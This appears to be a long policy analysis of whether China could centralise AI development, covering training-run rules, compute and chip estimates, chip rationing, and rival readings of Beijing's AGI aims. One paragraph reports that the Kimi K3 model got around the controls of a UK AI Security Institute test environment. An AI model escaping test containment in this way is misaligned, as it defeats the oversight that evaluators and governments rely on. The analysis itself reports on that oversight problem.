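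The same plan encourages work on AGI, though only to "explore" it. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese technology documents at Georgetown University, notes in the DigiChina forum that it also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and partners on state-funded projects. A government preparing to take over their research would more likely have reduced that freedom.

### What firms may train

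The export draft's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to transferring a model abroad and does not cap training. A developer could use ten times as many operations to train a model in China without a licence, as long as it did not transfer the model abroad. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take almost ten months to reach the threshold.

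No published Chinese rule in force appears to limit training compute, require notice before a large training run or give a particular official the power to halt one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in early November that China still had no national AI law. The Interim Measures on generative AI regulate training data but exempt research that a firm does not offer to the public. A May 2026 rule on AI agents requires developers to improve how they detect and stop improper behaviour by the agents, but it contains no comparable requirement on model size.

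Ethics review comes closest to a check on AI development itself, since a refusal could in principle stop a project before it started. Under trial rules in force since December 2023, institutions must have certain research approved by an ethics committee and then by outside experts. This includes developing algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at risk. But review depends on what the system might do to opinion or safety, so an enormous training run with no declared use of that kind might never be reviewed.

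TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, shows that officials are aware of the larger danger. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control the result. The framework has a chapter of safety guidelines for developing models, but it is not legally binding and calls innovation the first priority.

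Another gap in registration is that the CAC learns about a chatbot when a firm wants to release it, after the main training run has finished. A firm that built a model only to speed up its own research would have no reason to register it. Models of that kind drive the race in AI 2027.

Officials could still stop a training run. They could order a data centre to close for a security inspection, question the managers or telephone the founder, and few Chinese founders would challenge them in court. In a declared national mobilisation, a 2010 law would allow the state to requisition civilian property. Beijing also influences which chips firms buy. But somebody in government would have to know about the run and think it worth stopping before using any of these powers against it.

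### Swings between control and growth

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan's history for the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle in which leaders loosen the rules to encourage growth when they feel behind in technology and reassert control when they feel strong. How much control they think they can impose also depends on the state of the economy.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
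|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020, "Go-Go" | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Subsidies and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022, "Crackdown" | Level with or ahead of the US in key areas | Strong rebound in 2021 | Platform campaign; first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025, "Catch-Up" | Behind, after ChatGPT | Property crisis, youth unemployment | Softer generative AI rules |
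| From early 2025, "Crossroads" | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Undecided |

Singer and Sheehan say that confidence and the economy moved together until 2025, and that their divergence since then makes the current period unusually hard to predict. Their first period doesn't fit this pattern well, because the economy was growing well while China saw itself as behind in technology. Policy was loose anyway, so confidence in technology may matter more than growth. Four periods are also few to build a theory on, and Singer and Sheehan chose the dividing lines after the events.

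Late 2026 looks like a split within the last period. Chinese developers have more reason for confidence than in 2025. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. The Party-state has tightened control, as the cycle would predict, but mostly over cross-border activity, through limits on travel, takeovers, American money and exports.

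The government has been more careful at home. On 3 November an NDRC official promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a model's whole life cycle, which might eventually include training. He also promised transition periods to ease compliance and regulatory sandboxes, where firms can experiment under relaxed rules. The transition periods and sandboxes suggest that the NDRC is not planning another campaign like the one in 2020.

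### Is private ownership a formality?

One reading is that private ownership means little in China, because the Party can intervene whenever it wants. Regulators stopped Ma's listing within days, though he was the country's most famous businessman. Beijing also got its way with Manus, even though the company had moved abroad and found a foreign buyer. Firms that remember such cases may give officials what they want before anyone asks, so a lack of direct orders is little evidence that firms are independent. On this reading, the lack of a rule on training hardly matters, since officials could write one in a week or act without it.

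But intervention has hurt the economy and has often come late. The campaign began when the platforms already had hundreds of millions of users, and the government abandoned it once the economy suffered. Zhang calls the new five-year plan's approach "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a technology develop and step in when a concrete problem appears. This has helped Chinese firms grow quickly, but it would work poorly for a training run that had to be stopped before it finished.

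Officials also seem to know much less about research than about content. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators still concentrate on information security and that laboratories treat safety largely as compliance. Paul Triolo, one of the contributors, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable tester of advanced models, but finds little public evidence that it can demand access to a private firm's model before release or that its results affect approval. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that, as of July 2026, the authorities had only started to build a safety benchmark for AI models.

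Kimi K3 is an example of a risky model released despite state oversight. In August, after Moonshot had released the weights, the model got around the controls of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese officials may have known of the risk and accepted it. If they did not know, they learned of it from a foreign government's tests, when Beijing could no longer recall the weights.

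The first reading is right about what happens to a firm once the leadership has singled it out. Moonshot or DeepSeek would probably stop a training run if Xi's office told it to. The evidence that Beijing would know when to give that order is much weaker. The CAC built its expertise by testing what chatbots say about politics, and a model can pass those tests while being dangerous in ways the examiners never looked for.

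## Who controls China's AI computing power?

An official looking for a dangerous training run could start with chips, which are harder to hide than a dangerous ability inside a model. Compute is also the easiest part of AI 2027's Centralized Development Zone to compare with reality, because researchers can at least roughly count chips and megawatts.

### How much compute does China have?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. It divides the chips sold by the main designers among their buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and studies of large data centres. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese firms rent abroad.

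Smuggling could add a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales the number up for undetected cases. It also multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales. Combining the two methods, it estimates that smugglers had diverted 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

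ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) includes smuggled and rented chips in its count. The table's last column is a judgement about who could cut off new supply.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Washington or Beijing |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Either, but only with difficulty |
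| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Beijing; Washington in part, through equipment and memory |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Washington and the host countries |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 9% of a world total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI's two estimates together imply almost the same number. Rented chips raise China's share to about 14%. AI 2027's guess of 3 million inside China for mid-2026 looks a little high.

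In a separate calculation, ChinaTalk worked backwards from the compute that Chinese developers need to train their models and serve their users, and again arrived at 2.8 million. The two estimates match only because the second assumes that the chips do useful work at 20% of their capacity. At 30%, the second estimate would be about 1.9 million.

An official speech, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second.) If officials were counting in 16-bit arithmetic, as they usually do, this equals about 1.6 million H100s. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry, MIIT, wants 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, about six times the 2025 figure.

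All these totals compare chips by their theoretical peak speed. That undervalues Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory. The H20 may serve chatbot users better than an H100 does. The same measure probably overvalues Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI treats all Chinese buyers as one group, and its methodology (2026) assigns Huawei's entire output to that group. A breakdown by owner therefore has to rely on scattered reports of firms' spending.

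The internet platforms are among the largest owners. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan in July–September 2026, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba had planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. ByteDance buys from Huawei and the chipmaker Cambricon, designs its own chips and uses large clusters abroad.

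State-owned telephone operators may be almost as important. The Russian site Pravda.ru published an unconfirmed ranking of buyers of Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. China Mobile came first with 47 billion yuan, followed by ByteDance, China Telecom and DeepSeek. The top three accounted for 112.8 billion yuan. That would buy about 800,000 chips, most of a year's production, at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for the better version. The ranking therefore probably shows orders, some of which Huawei will fill much later. If the ranking is roughly right, the state owns a far larger share of the newest domestic chips than of any leading developer. But the operators rent out much of their compute, so China Mobile's chips may be running a private firm's models.

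Local governments own or sponsor many AI data centres, but no reliable total exists. State bodies also use smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese purchasing contracts and found that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

### The largest sites

In the AI 2027 scenario, the site at Tianwan draws 2 gigawatts in February 2027 and 4 by August. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei's site in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, puts its computing power at about 7% of Colossus 2's. With equally efficient chips, it would draw about 66 megawatts. Huawei's chips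 need more power for the same work, so the real figure could be two or three times higher, which is still a small fraction of 2 gigawatts.

Other well-known sites nearby are not much closer to the scenario. Lists of the world's biggest data centres often put China Telecom's park near Hohhot at 150 megawatts, much of it for ordinary servers. In 2024 China Mobile opened an AI centre in the same area with about 20,000 chips and 6.7 exaFLOPS, roughly the computing power of 7,000 H100s.

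DeepSeek is planning a larger project in Inner Mongolia, with data centres that should eventually reach gigawatt scale, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. The first 160,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, or 4% of the computing power that AI 2027 places at Tianwan in February 2027. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them, and DeepSeek intended to use them mainly for running models.

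China could build a 2-gigawatt site, since it adds power stations faster than any other country. Alibaba has a long-term target of 20 gigawatts across all its data centres, though its chief executive said in November that the company might lower it. The main obstacle to a Chinese CDZ is a shortage of chips to fill it, rather than electricity or construction.

### East Data, West Compute

Beijing does have a national plan for where compute should go, and it spreads data centres out. The NDRC and three other agencies launched the plan, "East Data, West Compute", in February 2022. It makes eight regions national computing hubs, which together contain ten data-centre clusters. Four of the hubs are around the big eastern cities and Chengdu–Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia (which has the Horinger cluster), Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap. Work that needs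 a quick response is supposed to stay near its users, while storage, backups and model training are supposed to move inland.

Local governments and investors then built far more AI data centres than customers wanted. After ChatGPT appeared, a new centre brought its district prestige and gave the builder a claim to cheap land, power and loans, whether or not anyone would use the centre. Many centres had small clusters of older or mixed chips, which made them useless for training a large model, and were too far from the cities to serve users well. Reuters reported in July 2025 that centres were running at only about 20 to 30% of capacity.

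The government responded by trying to connect the centres. MIIT has been working with the three state telephone operators on a network that would sell spare capacity across the country, with common technical standards by 2028. The science ministry has run a similar marketplace, the National Supercomputing Internet, since 2024. A university in Shanghai can now rent idle chips in another province without knowing who owns them, which reduces waste. But the network sends each job to a centre that has room for it, and does not combine the centres into one computer.

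By late 2026, developers were complaining of severe shortages of compute. In November, DeepSeek restricted its chatbot to free up chips for training, and Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3. Idle local centres evidently could not meet the demand, which suggests that a country's total compute is a misleading measure of how much a leading developer there can use.

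### Where new chips come from

Chinese chipmakers supplied 41% of the roughly 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025 and Nvidia supplied 55%, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. In a later report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will ship worldwide. Even if Beijing sent all of these chips to Tianwan, the site would have less than half of the scenario's 2 million H100-equivalents.

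Huawei's biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply its data. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of Korean HBM, which Epoch AI expects it to use up in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The shortage has already shaped the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt. The 950DT gets the scarce HBM, and Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of them in 2026, half of which would go to fill DeepSeek's order.

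Legal imports from Nvidia have been unreliable. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. The Trump administration later approved some sales of the stronger H200, but by November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping it. Smugglers meet some of the demand. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so dealers there can advertise them openly.

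Many of China's best models depend on compute outside the country. The Wall Street Journal reports that many Chinese laboratories have trained models in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use these centres for large training runs, because of the signal delay over long distances. A reader's objection that the delay should not matter is probably right, because the chips in a Malaysian data centre exchange data mostly with one another, and the developer in Beijing only sends instructions and collects results. How much compute Chinese firms rent is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

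In November 2026 Washington moved to close this route by requiring data centres to have an American licence to rent Chinese clients more than a certain amount of computing power, as AFP explains in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Within weeks, Zhipu's next flagship model was behind schedule, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The rule shows that Washington, not Beijing, controlled a large part of Chinese developers' compute. It may eventually give Beijing more control, since firms that can't rent abroad will have to use chips in China.

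### Guidance against buying Nvidia

Beijing has restricted purchases too. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the chip, and that September the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for another Nvidia model. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI chip pivot accelerates as US export restrictions bite* reports that state-funded data centres may not use foreign AI chips at all.

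Private firms cut their official purchases but kept looking for Nvidia's computing power elsewhere, mostly abroad. They also bought quickly once officials relented. In 2026 the government signalled that it might let some firms buy the RTX Pro 5500, a new Nvidia chip for professional computers, according to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. Chinese companies ordered about 6 million of the chips, worth some $70 billion, but expected to receive only tens of thousands within four months, according to *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, a Bloomberg report in The Standard. Some probably ordered more than they needed because they knew they would receive only a fraction.

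American restrictions seem to have changed the platforms' plans more than Beijing's guidance did. The guidance could keep Nvidia chips out of a firm's Chinese data centres, but it could not make the firm prefer Huawei's. Reuters reported only after the American rule in November that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget for 2027 to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes.

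### Who gets the scarce chips?

A government that rations chips can consolidate an industry without buying shares in any company. If officials gave one developer most of the new supply every year, its rivals would fall behind and their researchers would probably leave to join the developer with the chips.

Chinese officials already ration some chips, but they do it at the factory. Nearly all advanced Chinese chips depend on SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 (via Magzter) that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC's output was distributed and was trying to put Huawei first. This is consistent with an account from Shanghai by Paul Triolo, reported by Graylin and colleagues, in which he expects the government to work with SMIC, Huawei and other designers to allocate new capacity. Central and local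 governments have also demanded that the big chipmakers help raise production, and Hua Hong, the second largest contract manufacturer, has joined the effort, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

Favouring Huawei determines which company designs China's AI chips, but not which developers get them. Huawei sells to China Mobile, ByteDance, DeepSeek and many others, and has commercial reasons to keep several large customers happy. It also wants to export small quantities. Officials may tell it whom to serve first, and Triolo expects the earliest users of its largest system to be mostly state-backed clouds, telecom operators, state companies and Huawei's own model team. This would favour state-owned buyers, but the chips would still be spread among too many of them for a single project.

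The platforms also have a stake in how SMIC divides its production. Alibaba owns the chip unit T-Head, ByteDance designs its own chips, and Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame. All three plan to spend more on these alternatives. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, so more designers will have to compete for SMIC's capacity. If an official gives Huawei a production line that T-Head would have used, Alibaba's Qwen team gets fewer chips. This gives Beijing growing influence over individual developers, whether or not it intends to pick a winner. So far, reported orders and budgets show chips going to many buyers, rather than 80 to 90% going to one site as in the scenario.

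### Could China pool the chips it has?

Taking control of a country's chips is easier than using them together. In each step of a training run, groups of chips calculate adjustments to the weights from different batches of data. They then average their results before starting the next step, so the fast groups wait for the slowest. If an H100 group finishes in half the time that a group of older Huawei chips needs, it sits idle half the time. Engineers can give the weaker chips less data, but they have to keep adjusting the split as chips overheat or fail.

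Training a model on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips causes other problems. Code written for Nvidia's CUDA software has to be rewritten for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The chips have different amounts of memory, so part of a model that fits on one may not fit on another. They can also round numbers slightly differently, which makes an error in a long run very hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that domestic chips are scattered among developers and often defective, but concludes that this makes large training runs difficult but not impossible.

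Training across distant sites is hard mostly because of how much data has to travel between them. One full set of adjustments to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 5.6 terabytes. A 400-gigabit link between two provinces would take almost two minutes to carry that, while a training step may take only seconds. The operators could lay more fibre, or engineers could let each site train alone for a while before combining the results. Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* (2023) used the second approach, with about 500 steps between exchanges, but its models were thousands of times smaller than K3.

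Large clusters of one kind of chip avoid most of these difficulties. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them closely, up to 8,192 in its newest system. Meituan, a delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. A national project would do best to start with a few clusters like these and leave the small local centres out of the main training run.

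The small centres could still be useful for other work. Much of a modern model's training consists of attempting problems and learning from the successful attempts. Hundreds of sites can generate those attempts separately and send back only text, which takes very little bandwidth. Each site needs just enough chips to hold one copy of the model. A Chinese leader who wanted a national AI effort could therefore use much of the country's scattered compute where it already is.

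## Is China moving towards a single national AGI project?

Analysts disagree about whether any Chinese leader wants a single national AGI project. Some read nearly a decade of plans and speeches as evidence that the state is gradually building up a drive for AGI. Others read many of the same documents as a plan to put useful AI into factories and hospitals. Part of the disagreement is over a Chinese phrase that can refer to either kind of AI.

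### The case for a national drive

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces the goal of AGI through eight years of official texts. Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included theory for "general" AI among its research topics. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he called on the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. The "AI+" plan followed in August, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

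Johnson argues that China is both racing to AGI and spreading AI through its economy, which are usually treated as alternatives. In his account, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China abilities that no foreign government can cut off. Beijing pursues both through what it calls the "new national system". The state builds computing centres, funds contests and sets standards, and firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products.

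The idea of pooling the country's resources goes back to the 2017 plan. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China AI Strategy*, one of the plan's four principles was to use the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on major AI projects. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, gives AI much more weight than the previous one did. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six. Paul Triolo notes in the same forum that the plan explores very large computing clusters and promotes coordination between models, chips, cloud services and applications.

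Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The plan gives only half a sentence to exploring AGI, but ambitious officials may still act on it. Five-year plans usually affect the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, according to a secondhand claim from a commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

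Beijing's tighter controls in 2026 also fit this reading. Officials restricted travel by AI researchers and began registering exports of large models. In July, according to a Financial Times headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2026), they consulted companies about how to stop the West from acquiring advanced technology and star start-ups. A government planning to bring its best researchers together would first want to keep them in the country.

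### The Beijing institute and the Wuhan project

The clearest cases of state-backed AGI research are in institutes rather than firms. The city of Beijing and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its founding director, Zhu Songchun, had been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. He wants AI to learn from small amounts of data by acting in an environment, rather than from huge amounts of text. BIGAI's task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human, so its goal is close to AGI.

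*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University, describes a two-part attempt to apply this approach to a whole city. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into Wuhan's industry and science. In November 2022 a second group, led by Peking University with Zhu as chief scientist, opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator".

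The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual society of millions of people. Officials can test a policy there before applying it in the city. Zhu says they could also use it to monitor population flows. The AI agents in the simulator are supposed to learn from their surroundings, with values built in beforehand to guide what they explore and keep their conclusions acceptable to the Party. Its developers hope that helping to run the city will make the system more intelligent, which will in turn help it run the city better.

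Chinese technology programmes often begin with a local demonstration, and Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend this one if it looks promising. If they are right, foreigners who focus on DeepSeek and Nvidia chip counts may be watching the wrong organisations. An approach that needed little data might also need much less compute, which would weaken the best argument against a Chinese lead.

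But the Wuhan project is small so far. The city's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops in September 2024, roughly the speed of 400 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Zidong Taichu, the large model it hosts, has a claimed 100 billion parameters, less than 4% as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Much of the evidence for the simulator comes from the people building it. Even a virtual city useful for planning bus routes would be very far from a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work.

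The Chinese state spreads even its direct funding for AI research across several approaches to AGI. Hannas and colleagues treat the Institute of Automation and the Peking–Tsinghua–BIGAI group as the two largest state-funded AGI blocs in China. The institute builds on large models, while the Peking–Tsinghua–BIGAI group is seeking an alternative to them. China's main science funding body also supports several other approaches.

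### What does "general" mean?

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". A model that a bank and a hospital can both use is general-purpose but may still be much worse than a skilled person at most jobs. The table gives the most likely meaning in each case.

| Source of the phrase | What it covers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Mathematical models and theory for general AI, as one research topic | Unclear |
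| BIGAI, 2020 | Agents with core human cognitive abilities | AGI |
| Wuhan platform, 2021 | AI for local industry and science, with AGI as a later aim | Both |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Pooled compute, datasets and large models, plus "new paths" to general AI | Mostly general-purpose AI |
| Contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, 2023 | Practical applications by hundreds of firms and teams | General-purpose AI |
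| MIIT meeting, June 2025 | "General" large models alongside industry-specific ones | General-purpose AI |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Exploring paths to general AI | A distant research aim, perhaps AGI |

The MIIT meeting is the weakest of Johnson's examples. He concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy", but the officials were distinguishing general-purpose models from models built for one industry, as any software company does. The passages he quotes from the "AI+" plan don't contain the term "AGI", and he infers "applied AGI" from the plan's emphasis on AI agents and large models.

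Trivium and Johnson also disagree about which national document mentioned AGI first, although the same Chinese words appear in the plans of 2017 and 2026. Trivium can be right only if the words mean different things in the two plans, which is defensible because they describe a kind of theory in 2017 and a goal in 2026. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who contributed to the DigiChina forum, prefers the translation "general-purpose AI" even for 2026. She adds that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out its more immediate tasks, omits the term. Beijing probably regards AGI as worth researching, but a country that had begun a crash programme to build it would be unlikely to put it at the end of a sentence about robots and AI agents. If China were hiding such a programme, the plan would not be evidence either way.

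### The case for many firms and wide use

Kyle Chan took the opposite view in his April 2026 testimony to Congress, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Chan, 2026). He said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted AI as a general-purpose technology to improve a wide range of industries and services. Official media support his account. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, presents "AI Plus" as the key to the country's AI ambitions and reports that the Party's Central Committee wants to advance it "across the board". The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes a national system that mobilises resources and prioritises practical applications. The "national system" in Johnson's argument can therefore serve a policy of spreading AI just as well as a race to AGI.

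Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says the state uses financial incentives and public contracts to get firms to cooperate, without ordering them to build particular models. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the new plan was final because it wanted public contracts. Firms responding to the same incentives can look from outside like a single national project.

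Kendra Schaefer of Trivium reads the plan's proposals for pooling compute as a similarly ordinary attempt to get more work out of scarce chips. China uses cloud services much less than the United States does, and many state bodies keep their own small, inefficient data centres. The plan encourages them to move to big providers such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. This would concentrate computing power, but among competing companies.

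Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that these companies spend far more effort competing to survive than coordinating. They also depend on different customers. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from systems it installs on business customers' premises, while MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. A merged company would have to decide which of these businesses to keep. Graylin also claims that neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025, which would mean that central planning contributed little to China's most celebrated AI success.

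He compares the two countries to hunters in the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States pursues superintelligence, the stag, while China collects hares by putting AI to work in its economy. He assumes without proof that superintelligence requires cooperation, though an American company might build it alone. Still, the comparison describes fairly well how a Chinese official who doubted that AGI was close would see the choice.

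Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, gives reasons for such doubt in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. In his research on electricity and other general-purpose technologies, he found that they took decades to transform economies and armies, so a brief lead in inventing them mattered less than using them widely. Ding is criticising Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, and he offers no evidence that the Politburo shares his view. One reader objects that he gives too little thought to AI that rapidly improves itself, where a short lead might matter a lot.

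Policies that favour wide use of AI do not always achieve it. Ding has long argued that China is slow to spread new technology, noting that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) says China may be years ahead in deploying AI, and cites its robots, automated ports and hospitals. Both views could be right about different industries. But if Ding is right about the economy as a whole, Beijing still has much to do to spread the use of AI, and that work competes with AGI for money and chips.

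### A quarrel partly about words

Johnson and Graylin would give similar answers to most of the five tests for a megaproject. Johnson writes of a "single, state-directed project", but it includes several ministries, rival cities and private companies. Graylin describes competing firms, but concedes that the government can direct them when it sees a vital national interest at stake. He cites a recent case in which officials pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Neither man describes a merged organisation with a common stock of chips.

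Some of Johnson's evidence suggests that China's AGI effort is spread among competing companies. A footnote quotes the official account of the April 2025 Politburo session, which called for an innovation system led by enterprises. He also mentions that the investment firm Shanda hired a Tsinghua professor to build an AGI company that would compete with DeepSeek. Johnson takes this as private capital following the Party's priorities, which it may be, but it also gives China another rival laboratory.

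They do disagree on the factual question of whether China's leaders want to reach AGI soon and are directing the firms towards it. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, as a sign of what the Party-state believes. But Wu's company sells cloud computing, so such talk is good for business, and DeepSeek's founder had AGI ambitions of his own. The companies' enthusiasm shows that AGI research is under way in China, but not whether China's leaders wanted it.

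Where money, chips and staff go is better evidence than more speeches, which are unlikely to settle the question because Xi can urge the country to lead in AI without deciding how to get there. So far, competing companies and cloud operators account for the most capable models, the largest sums of money and most of the known chip orders.

### When has China centralized?

The People's Republic has run crash programmes before. The best known, "Two Bombs, One Satellite", produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. Mao Zedong's government decided in 1955 to build the bomb and lost Soviet help around 1960. In 1962 it set up a special committee under the premier, Zhou Enlai, with enough vice-premiers and ministers on it to give orders across the whole government. Leading physicists disappeared from public life. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical work on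 the bomb, spent 28 years in secret research. Even so, the work was spread across the country, with uranium enrichment in Lanzhou, weapons design in Qinghai and the test site in Xinjiang.

A recent effort to build chipmaking machines looks more like *AI 2027*. In December 2025 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is needed to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. According to the report, former ASML engineers helped copy the technology, some under false names. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes involving thousands of engineers, and one of Xi's closest allies oversaw the wider chip effort. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not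 yet made a working chip.

Huawei's role there is much like DeepCent's in the scenario, since a company that the state does not formally own leads a national collective under political supervision. Beijing can clearly still organise such a collective, but it chose to do so for chipmaking machines and left AI model developers to compete.

There are good reasons for the difference. Foreigners had already built an atomic bomb and an ultraviolet lithography machine, so Chinese planners knew both were possible and could tell whether their engineers had succeeded. Nobody has built AGI, and a single project might choose badly among larger language models, Zhu's simulated worlds and approaches that haven't been invented yet. Rival laboratories reduce that risk because they can try different approaches.

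The bomb also had no commercial market, and no Chinese company could hope to match ASML soon on its own. AI models, by contrast, have paying customers, willing investors and several capable Chinese makers. Zhou had few successful rival businesses to disrupt in 1962, but an official who merged DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team would risk three working laboratories to create a larger one that might fail.

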